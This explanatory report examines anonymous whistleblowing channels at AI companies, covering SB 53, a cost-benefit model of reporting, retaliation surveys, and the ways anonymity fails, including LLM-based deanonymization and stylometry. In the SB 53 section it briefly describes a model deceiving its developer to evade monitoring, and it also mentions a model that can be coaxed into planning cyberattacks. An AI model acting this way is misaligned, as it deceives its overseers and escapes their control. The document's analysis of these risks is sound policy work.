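# Anonymous reporting channels at AI companies, and whether employees expect reward or punishment for using them

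## What does it mean to report bad behaviour at an AI company?

A whistleblower is someone with inside knowledge who reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. People have done this for decades in banks, power companies and intelligence agencies. Whistleblowing matters at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because they test their own products for danger, largely under rules they wrote themselves, and publish only part of what they find. If a team skips a safety test, colleagues may be the only people who could notice.

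A reporting channel is any defined route for a report, such as a hotline, web form, email address or named officer. Setting one up is fairly easy, but getting people to use it is harder, because an employee who expects to lose her job for reporting, or expects nobody to act on the report, will probably keep quiet even if the channel is well designed.

### The basic terms

An internal report stays inside the company. It may go to a manager, a hotline, the board, or the compliance team, which checks that the company obeys the law and its own rules. An external report goes to a regulator, a legislature, the police, the press or the public.

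Many whistleblowers end up reporting both internally and externally. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report outside their organisation, and more than 80% made their last report outside it. The sample comes from public lists of notable cases, so it misses problems that a manager fixed quietly, and the real share of reports that stay internal is presumably higher. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's leaks says almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with tried an official channel, and failed, before they approached the media or legislators.

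An anonymous report is one whose recipient does not know who made it and has no one to ask. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it but promises to limit who else finds out. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the risks differ. The recipient of a confidential report can break the promise, while the recipient of an anonymous one may be able to work out who wrote it from its contents, for example if the team has only six people. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) offers both kinds of reporting. Names in an ordinary report go only to people who need to know them. For anonymous reports through its hotline, the Integrity Line, OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata (the technical traces a message leaves) that would identify the sender.

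Retaliation is any harm done to someone because they reported, from dismissal to exclusion from projects. OpenAI's definition includes quiet forms, such as deliberately isolating a person who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Employers can hardly do without that exception, but people will argue over how it is applied, since a manager can punish someone through a poor review. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the industry to publish its whistleblowing policies, reports one AI company insider's plausible guess that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

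### What there is to report

Some bad behaviour at an AI company, such as fraud, bribery, harassment or theft, could happen at any company. Companies have long handled reports of this kind, and the rules are mostly clear.

Breaching a safety framework, a company's published rules for testing and limiting dangerous AI models, is a newer kind of bad behaviour. Examples of these frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July 2026. They began as voluntary promises. As late as June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that a company might break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety protocol.

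California changed that three months later with a statute, SB 53. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for their frontier models. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation.

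The same statute also bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework or about "catastrophic risk". Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

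Bad behaviour can also mean concealing an incident. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One example of such an incident is a model that, outside any test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Often only the company's staff will know when it discovered the incident.

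### Dangers that break no rule

The hardest reports concern conduct that is dangerous but may be legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple infrastructure and do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company, under pressure to keep up with its rivals, adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and launches the model. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53, thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was unlawful.

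SB 53 is of limited help here. Tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below its $1 billion threshold, so the false statement might not count as one about catastrophic risk unless the attacks threatened many lives. The statement would still be unlawful if it misdescribed the company's compliance with its own framework. The flimsy safeguards might be lawful if the framework did not require better ones.

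Cases like this are common in AI because the technology develops faster than the rules for it. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time the courts had settled whether it was legal, new sites with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule on those until 2005. AI models also acquire abilities that nobody planned for, and measurements of those abilities are rough. When OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

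Even where a rule exists, people may dispute its meaning. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching that same model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required at the High level. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous", as Fortune (2026) reported in February. By July, experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly put those safeguards in place, according to a later Fortune (2026) article. An employee who had reported the matter internally would have had to argue about the framework's wording with the people who wrote it.

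Reporting systems built around lawbreaking are poorly suited to concerns about AI risk. An investigator normally establishes what someone did and whether it broke a rule. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is a forecast, and competent colleagues may disagree with it in good faith. Legal protection has often depended on the reporter identifying a broken law, which is why a group of current and former AI company employees argued in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough for them.

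OpenAI deals with the problem by running two processes. It investigates reports of misconduct, using documents and interviews to reach a conclusion. For an "AI safety concern", the compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation, and it may end with a finding that the matter was a business decision. That seems fair for a real disagreement about risk. But OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, and an *intentional* violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. Which process applies can therefore depend on somebody's intent, which the person reporting usually cannot see.

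### What is different about these workplaces

AI companies are secretive. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures taken against them. There is secrecy inside the companies too. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that senior managers, directors and employees on other projects may all be unable to tell whether the company is following its framework. The few people who can tell are valuable witnesses, but they are also easy to identify.

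Outsiders have little evidence for checking claims. Homewood and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether each company follows its safety framework, and by 2025 Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to such reviews. Reviewers still depend heavily on the documents and people the company gives them access to.

Employees who report bad behaviour can put a lot of money at risk, because AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares or similar stakes, which may be worth far more than the salary. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without stating a cause, and Transformer notes that dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts. Until a public outcry in 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Reporting may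 also strain relations with colleagues, since a report that delays a launch may lower the value of everyone's shares.

Moving to another company is also hard. Only 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025, so a specialist in testing models for dangerous abilities has few possible employers, and a reputation for trouble could reach all of them. Someone on an employer-sponsored work visa who loses their job can also lose the right to stay in the country. Beri and Baker suggest that the US government grant international AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people who help law enforcement.

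### An example: the skipped test

Suppose an engineer works for a large AI developer in California. Before any launch, the company's safety framework requires a test of whether the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Two weeks after a launch, she looks for the test results to compare them with another model's. She finds no results, and no record of the test in the computing logs. Yet the safety summary published with the model lists the test as complete.

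She doesn't yet know what she has found. Another team may have run the test on a different system, or managers may have accepted results from a nearly identical earlier version. Whoever wrote the summary may have copied the list from a plan without checking it. Or somebody may have dropped the test to meet the launch date and covered it up. Her evidence fits all of these explanations, and the law would not treat them alike. SB 53's good-faith exemption could excuse an honest error in the summary, but it does not cover failure to run a required test.

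Her simplest option is to ask the person in charge of the test. That may clear the matter up in five minutes, but that person will then know she noticed. At some companies she could look further without accusing anyone. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees request a summary of test results, within limits for highly sensitive information.

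An employee who is worried about something at the company can report it internally to her manager, to compliance or to the legal department, under her own name or through an anonymous hotline. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A serious report might reach the board. At OpenAI, for example, compliance staff can pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

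Outside the company, she could use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline or write to a member of Congress. If she believes the summary misled investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, may be interested. She could also go to a journalist or post what she knows online, usually with much weaker legal protection. She might talk to a lawyer before doing any of this. She could also do nothing, in which case the untested model stays in use.

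### What the employer may fairly protect

The company has legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Its training methods are trade secrets worth a great deal to competitors, and Bullock and Arnold accept that a whistleblower law drawn too broadly could let disgruntled employees take them. The greatest worry is theft of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's controls. Test results can also be sensitive if they show how to get dangerous help from a model.

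Checking for wrongdoing can itself create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later exploited it to access sensitive data from the bank Capital One. Limiting who can see sensitive data and where they can send it is a normal precaution for a company that holds it.

The accused also deserve fair treatment. In the example, the head of testing may have had written permission to use the earlier results. She is entitled to hear the allegation and answer it before anyone decides she lied. This is harder when the accuser is anonymous and investigators cannot easily ask them further questions. OpenAI promises a process fair to both sides and withdraws protection from anyone who knowingly makes a false report. A mistaken report is still protected if the person making it reasonably believed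 it.

These interests can conflict with the reporter's own. Under OpenAI's policy, taking documents outside the company's systems is theft "unless protected by law". So if the engineer copies the logs to a personal drive because she fears someone will delete them, she may be investigated herself. Her employer can then discipline her for the copying and deny that the report was a factor, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether that is true. OpenAI and three former safety staff were in such a dispute in October 2026. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they called that a pretext and warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

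## How does an employee decide whether to report?

The chilling effect that the dismissed OpenAI staff warned of was a change in beliefs, in which some of their former colleagues presumably came to expect worse consequences for speaking up. A short formula shows how much such expectations matter.

### A simple model

An employee reports if the gains she expects exceed the costs she expects:

p·V + R > q·L + c

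- p is the chance, as she sees it, that the report leads to action.
- V is the value she puts on that action.
- R is any reward for reporting.
- q is the chance, as she sees it, that someone identifies her and punishes her.
- L is what the punishment would cost her.
- c is the effort and social cost of reporting, which she bears whatever happens.

Hardly anyone does this calculation explicitly, and V is hard to express in dollars. One way to estimate it is to ask how much of her own money the employee would pay to have the problem fixed. The formula is still useful because it shows how much a belief has to change before the decision changes.

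Both p and q are beliefs. Staff who expect punishment won't report, even at a company that has never punished anyone for it, and new hires who don't know better may file plenty of reports at a vindictive company. False beliefs can last a long time. If everyone at a fair company expects punishment, nobody reports, so nobody ever sees a reporter treated well. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a report that ends well usually stays private, while a firing may reach the news.

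Staff at AI companies have little to base these beliefs on. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders with concerns, surveyed employees of the leading developers. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview with the group's founder. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures.

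### The skipped test in numbers

Suppose an engineer can find no trace of the biological weapons test that her company's safety summary lists as complete. All the figures in this example are invented. Being fired would cost her about $2 million in shares. She would give up $300,000 to have the test run and the summary corrected, and she thinks a report has a 30% chance of achieving this. She also thinks she has a 10% chance of being fired if she reports under her own name. She values the time, worry and awkwardness of reporting at $10,000, and nobody is offering a reward.

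With these numbers, reporting is worth $90,000 to her and costs her $210,000, so she keeps quiet. The table shows some changes that would alter her decision.

| Situation | Expected gain (p·V + R) | Expected cost (q·L + c) | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs: p = 30%, q = 10%, no reward | $90,000 | $210,000 | No |
| An anonymous channel cuts q to 3% | $90,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
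| Visible follow-up raises p to 75% | $225,000 | $210,000 | Yes |
| A reward worth $130,000 | $220,000 | $210,000 | Yes |
| Smaller changes together: p = 45%, q = 7%, reward worth $20,000 | $155,000 | $150,000 | Yes |

Anonymity can lower q, which depends on how likely she thinks she is to be identified and how likely she would then be to lose her job. If she thinks an anonymous report would leave a 30% chance of identification, and the chance of dismissal after that is still 10%, then q is 3%. That is below her tipping point of 4%, so she would report. But anonymity can also lower p, because investigators may drop a report if they can't ask its author questions. If p fell from 30% to 20%, the report would be worth only $60,000 to her, and she would keep quiet even with the anonymous channel.

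The chance of follow-up would have to rise much more to change her mind. She would need to believe that the chance of action is above 70%, which is a lot to expect of any complaints process, especially if managers may legitimately conclude that the matter was a business decision. The threshold is high because she has so much to lose. Each percentage point of q costs her $20,000, while each percentage point of p is worth only $3,000. A colleague with the same beliefs but $200,000 in shares would face an expected cost of $30,000 and would report without any of these changes.

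The cash figure in the table is what the reward is worth to her today. A government reward programme pays people whose information leads to a penalty, but she might wait years and get nothing. If she thought she had a 10% chance of being paid, the payment would have to exceed $1.2 million to make up her $120,000 shortfall.

The formula probably makes reporting look more attractive than it is. It treats a 10% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to losing $200,000 for certain, but most people would pay more than $200,000 to avoid a 10% chance of losing most of their wealth. Someone could also lose more than $2 million. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

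### When several people know

The engineer may not be the only one who has noticed the missing results. Her report makes a difference only if no one else would report them. If someone else would, she can get what she wants without taking any risk.

Suppose an employee has the anonymous channel, so that reporting is worth $90,000 to her and costs her $70,000. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a colleague will report, her own report adds three quarters of $90,000, or $67,500. That is less than the cost, so she waits, and her colleagues may be reasoning the same way.

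Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, and in it, adding witnesses can make a report less likely. Suppose every witness has the same $90,000 and $70,000 at stake, and all report at the same rate, one at which no witness can gain by reporting more or less often. A single witness always reports. With two witnesses, each reports 22% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With six, each reports about 5% of the time, and the chance of any report falls to 26%.

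Real witnesses have some advantages that this calculation leaves out. A larger group makes an anonymous reporter harder to identify, and several people telling the same story are harder to ignore. Witnesses can also talk to each other, though this carries its own risks. Giving one person a clear duty to report may help too. Casal and Bogui surveyed 330 management accountants for *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing* and found that those who saw reporting as part of their role were more inclined to stay and report.

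Employees also consider whether they are responsible for reporting before they weigh the costs. Bjørkelo and Bye, in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*, describe a standard account in which a person first recognises that something is wrong, then sees that nobody is correcting it, then decides that she is responsible for reporting it and able to. She compares the costs and benefits only after that. An engineer who assumes that another team must have run the test would not reach that comparison.

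Other people's expectations also affect the decision. Bjørkelo and Bye cite a study of Israeli military officers who read about improper conduct, such as a superior's false report of engine running time. The officers' beliefs about what people important to them would want were a better predictor of their willingness to report than their own attitudes to reporting. In the formula, these expectations belong in c, which could be negative for someone whose colleagues expect her to speak up.

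### Thirty people who reported

Beri and Baker's 30 cases give some idea of what these motives look like in practice. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and what followed. They preferred first-hand interviews and established news outlets as sources, and left a field blank when they weren't confident of the answer. Many of their results are therefore ranges, in which the lower figure counts only the clear cases and the upper figure adds all the unclear ones.

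The average whistleblower was 45, and most were mid-level employees or executives. In 26 of the 30 cases, the person appeared to have at least partly moral motives, and in the other four the motives were unclear. Morality was rarely the only motive. At least ten people held a grudge, and eight stood to gain financially. The low number with a financial motive is weak evidence about how much money motivates whistleblowers, because only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend cash rewards for AI whistleblowers.

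Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what each party stood to gain. They don't think the bias explains their result. They also cite an earlier study of people who had reported pharmaceutical companies under a law entitling them to 15–25% of the money recovered. Even these whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

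A moral motive can enter the formula in two ways. An employee who cares a great deal about the outcome has a high V, so a small chance of success may be enough for her to report. Another employee may feel obliged to report whether or not it works. She gets something from reporting even when p is zero, so an ordinary calculation of consequences won't predict what she does.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%.

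Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 13 cases, doubt that anyone would act in at least 12, and social pressure in at least 14. The sample is too small for the differences between these counts to be meaningful. For each deterrent, the sources gave no information in a large share of cases, so the true figures could be much higher, up to 83% for both fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act.

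Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two were later exposed. Beri and Baker list some reasons to go public. For instance, everyone can then see if the employer punishes the person who reported. They suspect that stress also helps explain why so few sought anonymity, since people in distress may not think through how to protect themselves.

### What famous cases leave out

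Beri and Baker picked cases at random from public lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. But everyone in the sample reported a problem and succeeded in drawing attention to it, so the sample leaves out colleagues who knew and kept quiet, and people whose reports drew no attention.

This limits what we can learn from the motives. If 87% of the colleagues who stayed silent also had strong moral views, morality would not explain who reports. The evidence on deterrents is limited too, because the dataset includes only fears that somebody overcame. The fears that keep people quiet could be stronger or different. Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who stayed silent and used it in judging motives, but it was too incomplete to publish.

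Fame also distorts particular numbers. A dismissed whistleblower makes a better news story than one whose manager thanked her, so 57–67% is probably too high for whistleblowers in general. The 13% who sought anonymity is almost certainly too low, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, since a named person is easier to write about. Recent AI cases point the same way. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists, alongside six named whistleblowers whose cases had unfolded over several years. (The journalists may have known who their sources were, which would make those reports confidential rather than anonymous.)

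### What people say they would do

Larger studies avoid the bias towards fame, but they tend to ask people whether they would report, because people who have reported are much harder to find. Wetherell and Pendell, in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, describe Gallup polling in which about nine in ten employees planned to report unethical behaviour, but only 40% of those who knew of some had reported it.

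*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had reported. Only two of the studies measured both intention and actual reporting. Bjørkelo and Bye report that the average correlation between intention and actual reporting was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

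The meta-analysis also found that the threat of retaliation made people less willing to report in a hypothetical case, but had no clear relationship with whether they had actually reported. Taken alone, the second result would seem to contradict the formula and imply that companies needn't worry about q.

Bjørkelo and Bye think the timing of the questions may explain it. Researchers usually ask people about their fears after they have reported or kept quiet, and by then experience has changed the answer. In one large survey of US federal employees from the 1980s, those who had reported outside their organisation saw a greater risk of retaliation than any other group, including those who had stayed silent. Some of them may already have suffered retaliation, so we can't tell from their answers how afraid they were when they decided. The same problem affects the correlation of 0.05. In one of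 the two studies behind it, researchers asked fast food workers whether they would report a colleague for stealing fries and whether they had done so in the past year, so they were comparing what workers planned to do with what they had already done.

In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) tried to compare real and imagined reporting decisions directly by surveying 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Employees who had suspected a serious economic crime at their company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said whether they would report one. Fear reduced reporting in both groups, and in the main analysis its effect was four times as large for real decisions as for imagined ones.

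The fourfold difference is weaker evidence than it seems. People facing an imagined crime answered on a scale from 1 to 5, while Oelrich coded real decisions as either 1 or 5, which tends to make effects in that group look larger. When Oelrich compared the real decisions with only the most definite imagined answers, the difference nearly vanished and was no longer statistically significant. The group facing real decisions was also small, at 215 people, and they were recalling their fears afterwards. The simpler finding still holds that frightened people report less, in both real and imagined cases.

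### How many reporters suffer for it?

The best-known regular survey comes from the Ethics and Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit. Its latest US figures, in *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), are based on answers from 2,845 employees of for-profit businesses between August 2022 and January 2023. 46% had observed misconduct, and 64% of those reported it, down from 75% in 2017. Of those who reported, 49% said they had suffered retaliation. Out of every 1,000 employees, 460 observed misconduct, about 294 reported it, and about 144 said they had suffered retaliation for reporting.

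That 49% is hard to interpret because the figure has varied so much between surveys. According to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), the US retaliation rate was 22% in an earlier round, up from 15% two years before. It was 22% again in 2013, 44% in ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), and 66% in 2020, before falling to 49%. These swings are too large to be due to chance, since about 840 people in the latest survey had reported misconduct, which gives a margin of error of three or four percentage points. It is also hard to believe that retaliation by American managers really tripled between 2013 and 2020 and then fell sharply.

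One reason for the spread is that retaliation covers so many things. In the 2011 survey, it ranged from a snub by colleagues to a pay cut. In the latest survey, the main form was exclusion, such as being ignored by a supervisor or other staff. Small changes in wording, or in what people consider retaliation, could greatly change how many snubs are counted.

Employees also have to guess at their managers' motives. Someone who gets a dull assignment after making a report may think it is retaliation when the manager was only filling a gap in the schedule. JD Supra's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*, written for compliance staff, says it is a misconception that feeling retaliated against proves retaliation, and recommends giving employees plain definitions and examples. Employees also miss real retaliation, since they may never learn why they were passed over for a promotion.

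Survey results vary with who is asked, which country they work in and which employers are included. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, four in ten board members had suffered or witnessed retaliation for reporting, against 16% of employees. Those figures include witnesses, so they aren't comparable with ECI's. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Global Workplace Survey* gives rates from 29% in China to 74% in India. ECI first gave the US reporting rate for its 2017 survey as 69%, but its later series, restricted to for-profit companies, has 75%.

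All these surveys can measure retaliation only among employees who reported. If the employees most likely to face retaliation stay silent, the published rate understates the risk they would face by reporting.

ECI's own explanation is that retaliation rises when reporting does. Employees who work on the road, for example at clients' sites, reported 78% of the time and suffered retaliation 74% of the time, while remote staff had the lowest rates of both. But the explanation doesn't fit the period between 2017 and 2020, when reporting fell while retaliation rose sharply, although the retaliation figures for those years may cover slightly different groups of workers.

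The headline rate is a poor guide to q for the engineer. Suppose she expects a 45% chance of a cold shoulder, which she would pay $20,000 to avoid, and a 5% chance of being dismissed and losing her $2 million. The cold shoulder adds $9,000 to her expected cost, and the dismissal adds $100,000. She needs to know how often her own company dismisses people after they report, which she can't learn from a general survey.

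### Is it fear or futility?

Futility, the belief that a report would change nothing, keeps p low, while fear keeps q high. The two seem to silence about equal numbers of people. *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024), from the Institute of Business Ethics, gives survey results from 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Fear for their jobs and doubt that the organisation would take corrective action deterred 34% each. Nelson's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported* gives the UK figures from the same survey as 40% for fear and 42% for doubt.

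Some other figures make fear look far more important, mainly because of how the researchers asked. In ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which covered more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, 62% saw at least one personal risk in reporting, and 24% did not trust that their report would stay confidential. But the reasons ECI lists there are all harms to the reporter, so the results can't show how fear compares with the belief that reporting would change nothing. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees, highlights a 2025 finding that 59% of people who said they would not report misconduct cited fear of retaliation, but this finding also concerns what people imagine they would do.

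The two beliefs are also difficult to separate. Oelrich's measure of fear combined worries about trouble at work, a careless investigation and a leak of the reporter's identity. The worry about a careless investigation is about futility. People who had one of these worries tended to have the others, which makes sense, because a company that ignores reports is unlikely to protect the people who make them. Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), which drew on 1.2 million employee responses, found that confidence and reporting were both higher among employees whose managers often discussed ethics with them. These employees were 43 points more likely to believe the company would act on a concern and 30 points more likely to report misconduct. Managers who hold such conversations probably differ in other ways too, so the conversations may not fully explain these differences.

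Fear of retaliation and a belief that reporting is futile may still lead to different behaviour. In Casal and Bogui's study, accountants who expected a report to work were more inclined to stay and report, while those who expected retaliation were more inclined to leave. An AI company could therefore lose its most worried safety staff without receiving a report from them.

Fear and the belief that nobody will act also need different remedies. If the engineer had no fear, so that q is zero, she would report even though she sees only a 30% chance of success. If she were certain that nobody would act, even a perfectly anonymous hotline would give her no reason to report, unless someone paid her or she felt she had to report anyway.

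## What makes an anonymous channel secure?

An anonymous channel is meant to lower q, the chance that someone identifies the reporter and punishes her. Hotline software removes some ways to identify her, but someone could still do so through the employer's network, its files or the report itself.

### One report, from form to investigator

Companies often rent their hotline from an outside vendor such as NAVEX, which runs the widely used EthicsPoint system. Suppose the engineer who can find no trace of the biological weapons test decides to use one.

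The employee opens the vendor's web page, describes what she found, attaches any files and leaves the name field blank. As NAVEX's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the system then gives her a case number, called a report key, and she chooses a password. She uses both to open a mailbox on the vendor's site. At Wake Forest University, which uses EthicsPoint, anyone who loses either one has to file a new report. This is inconvenient, but sending her a reminder would require having her address.

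The report goes to a case manager, usually in the compliance team, who assigns an investigator. NAVEX says its system does not show a report to the people accused in it. The investigator posts questions in the mailbox. According to NAVEX's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns*, the first message is often just a generic assurance that someone is looking into the matter. Nobody can alert the engineer to a new question, so the exchange continues only if she logs in again.

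| Step | What the vendor can see | What the case team can see | What others at the company can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| She opens the form | Her internet address, at least while the page loads | Nothing | IT staff can see the visit if she uses a work device or network |
| She submits the report | The text and files | The text, the files and the time | Nothing, if the case team keeps it confidential |
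| She answers questions in the mailbox | Her internet address again, and the messages | The messages and their times | IT staff can see the visit, as before |
| The investigator interviews staff | Any notes stored in the system | The answers | Those interviewed can guess what the report alleged |

The last step, asking the head of testing where the results are, is easy to overlook. The investigator's question reveals that somebody noticed they were missing.

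### What "cannot unmask" covers

Vendors' claims about anonymity vary in strength. NAVEX says that it keeps no connection logs containing IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, and that its contracts commit it not to pursue a reporter's identity. Without such logs, NAVEX would be unable to use them to trace a reporter, while the contract is only a promise not to try. EQS, another vendor, says in *Give your people a safe way to speak up* that its product, Integrity Line, keeps no IP address, device fingerprint or other metadata that could identify a person. OpenAI's hotline appears to run on this product, judging by its name and web address. OpenAI's own promise is narrower. It says that it cannot access the metadata, which would be true even if the vendor kept some.

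Employees can rarely check such claims, and some of the claims are doubtful. EthicsPortal, a small vendor, says in *Security* that it stores a hash, or scrambled version, of each visitor's IP address to block floods of requests, and that nobody can recover the address from the hash. But many connections still use an older type of address, of which there are only about 4.3 billion, and a good graphics card can hash billions per second. Unless the vendor mixed in a secret before hashing, anyone with the stored hash could hash every possible address until one matched.

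A vendor that stores nothing cannot hand anything over, even to a court, but this protects an employee only from traces on the vendor's side. One question NAVEX answers comes from an employee who worries that her company's log of the websites her PC visits will identify her. NAVEX replies that it keeps no such log itself, and adds that she could use a computer outside work, for example at a library. She should use an outside computer, because NAVEX's lack of a log does not affect what her employer records.

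### Devices, access logs and files

Encryption normally hides what the engineer types from whoever runs the network, but not which site she visits. On a work laptop, management software may also record her screen or keystrokes. AI companies have good reason to monitor their machines closely, but this monitoring can also record a visit to the hotline. Using a personal device on a home or mobile connection avoids most of this exposure.

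Access logs can identify an employee who reports anonymously, and they are hard to avoid because she created the entries before she decided to report. Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner were the two whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample who lost their anonymity. Manning had confided in a stranger online, who went to the authorities. Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept in 2017. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

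The engineer has a similar problem. Perhaps 300 people have permission to open the folder where the test results should be, but if only four have opened it since the launch, anyone who checks the log can narrow the suspects to four.

Files can also identify the person who sends them. A document may store its author's name, and a photo may store where it was taken. EthicsPortal says it strips this metadata from uploads, but that doesn't remove marks in the text itself. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Ten such gaps allow 2^10, or 1,024, versions. An employee can avoid this risk by describing a document in their own words, though investigators then have less evidence.

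AI makes searching for a source much faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI's security team hunts for leaks by giving a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or conversations containing the published information and lists who had access. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and nothing suggests it has used the tool on hotline reports. But the tool would presumably work on them, so staff have to trust the company to keep its leak investigators away from the hotline.

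### Writing style

Researchers have long been able to guess a text's author from habits such as word choice and punctuation. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) describes the standard techniques as worryingly accurate even with many candidate authors. Language models make the job easier and can use a text's content as well as its style.

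Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from their posts. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked the agent to find the person by searching the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to hide.

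An employer can more easily work out who wrote a complaint, because it has far fewer candidates and plenty of writing by each one. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, cites a method that picked the right author out of ten about 85% of the time, using one sample of each person's writing. The texts were film reviews and blog posts, which may reveal more of a person's style than a short complaint would.

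A test on scientific papers is closer to the situation in a specialised AI team. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors, all experts in the field. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is worse than chance, so comparing the model with them overstates its ability. The model did much better when the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, so it relied heavily on subject matter. A report about a missing biological weapons test will likewise point to the people who work on such tests.

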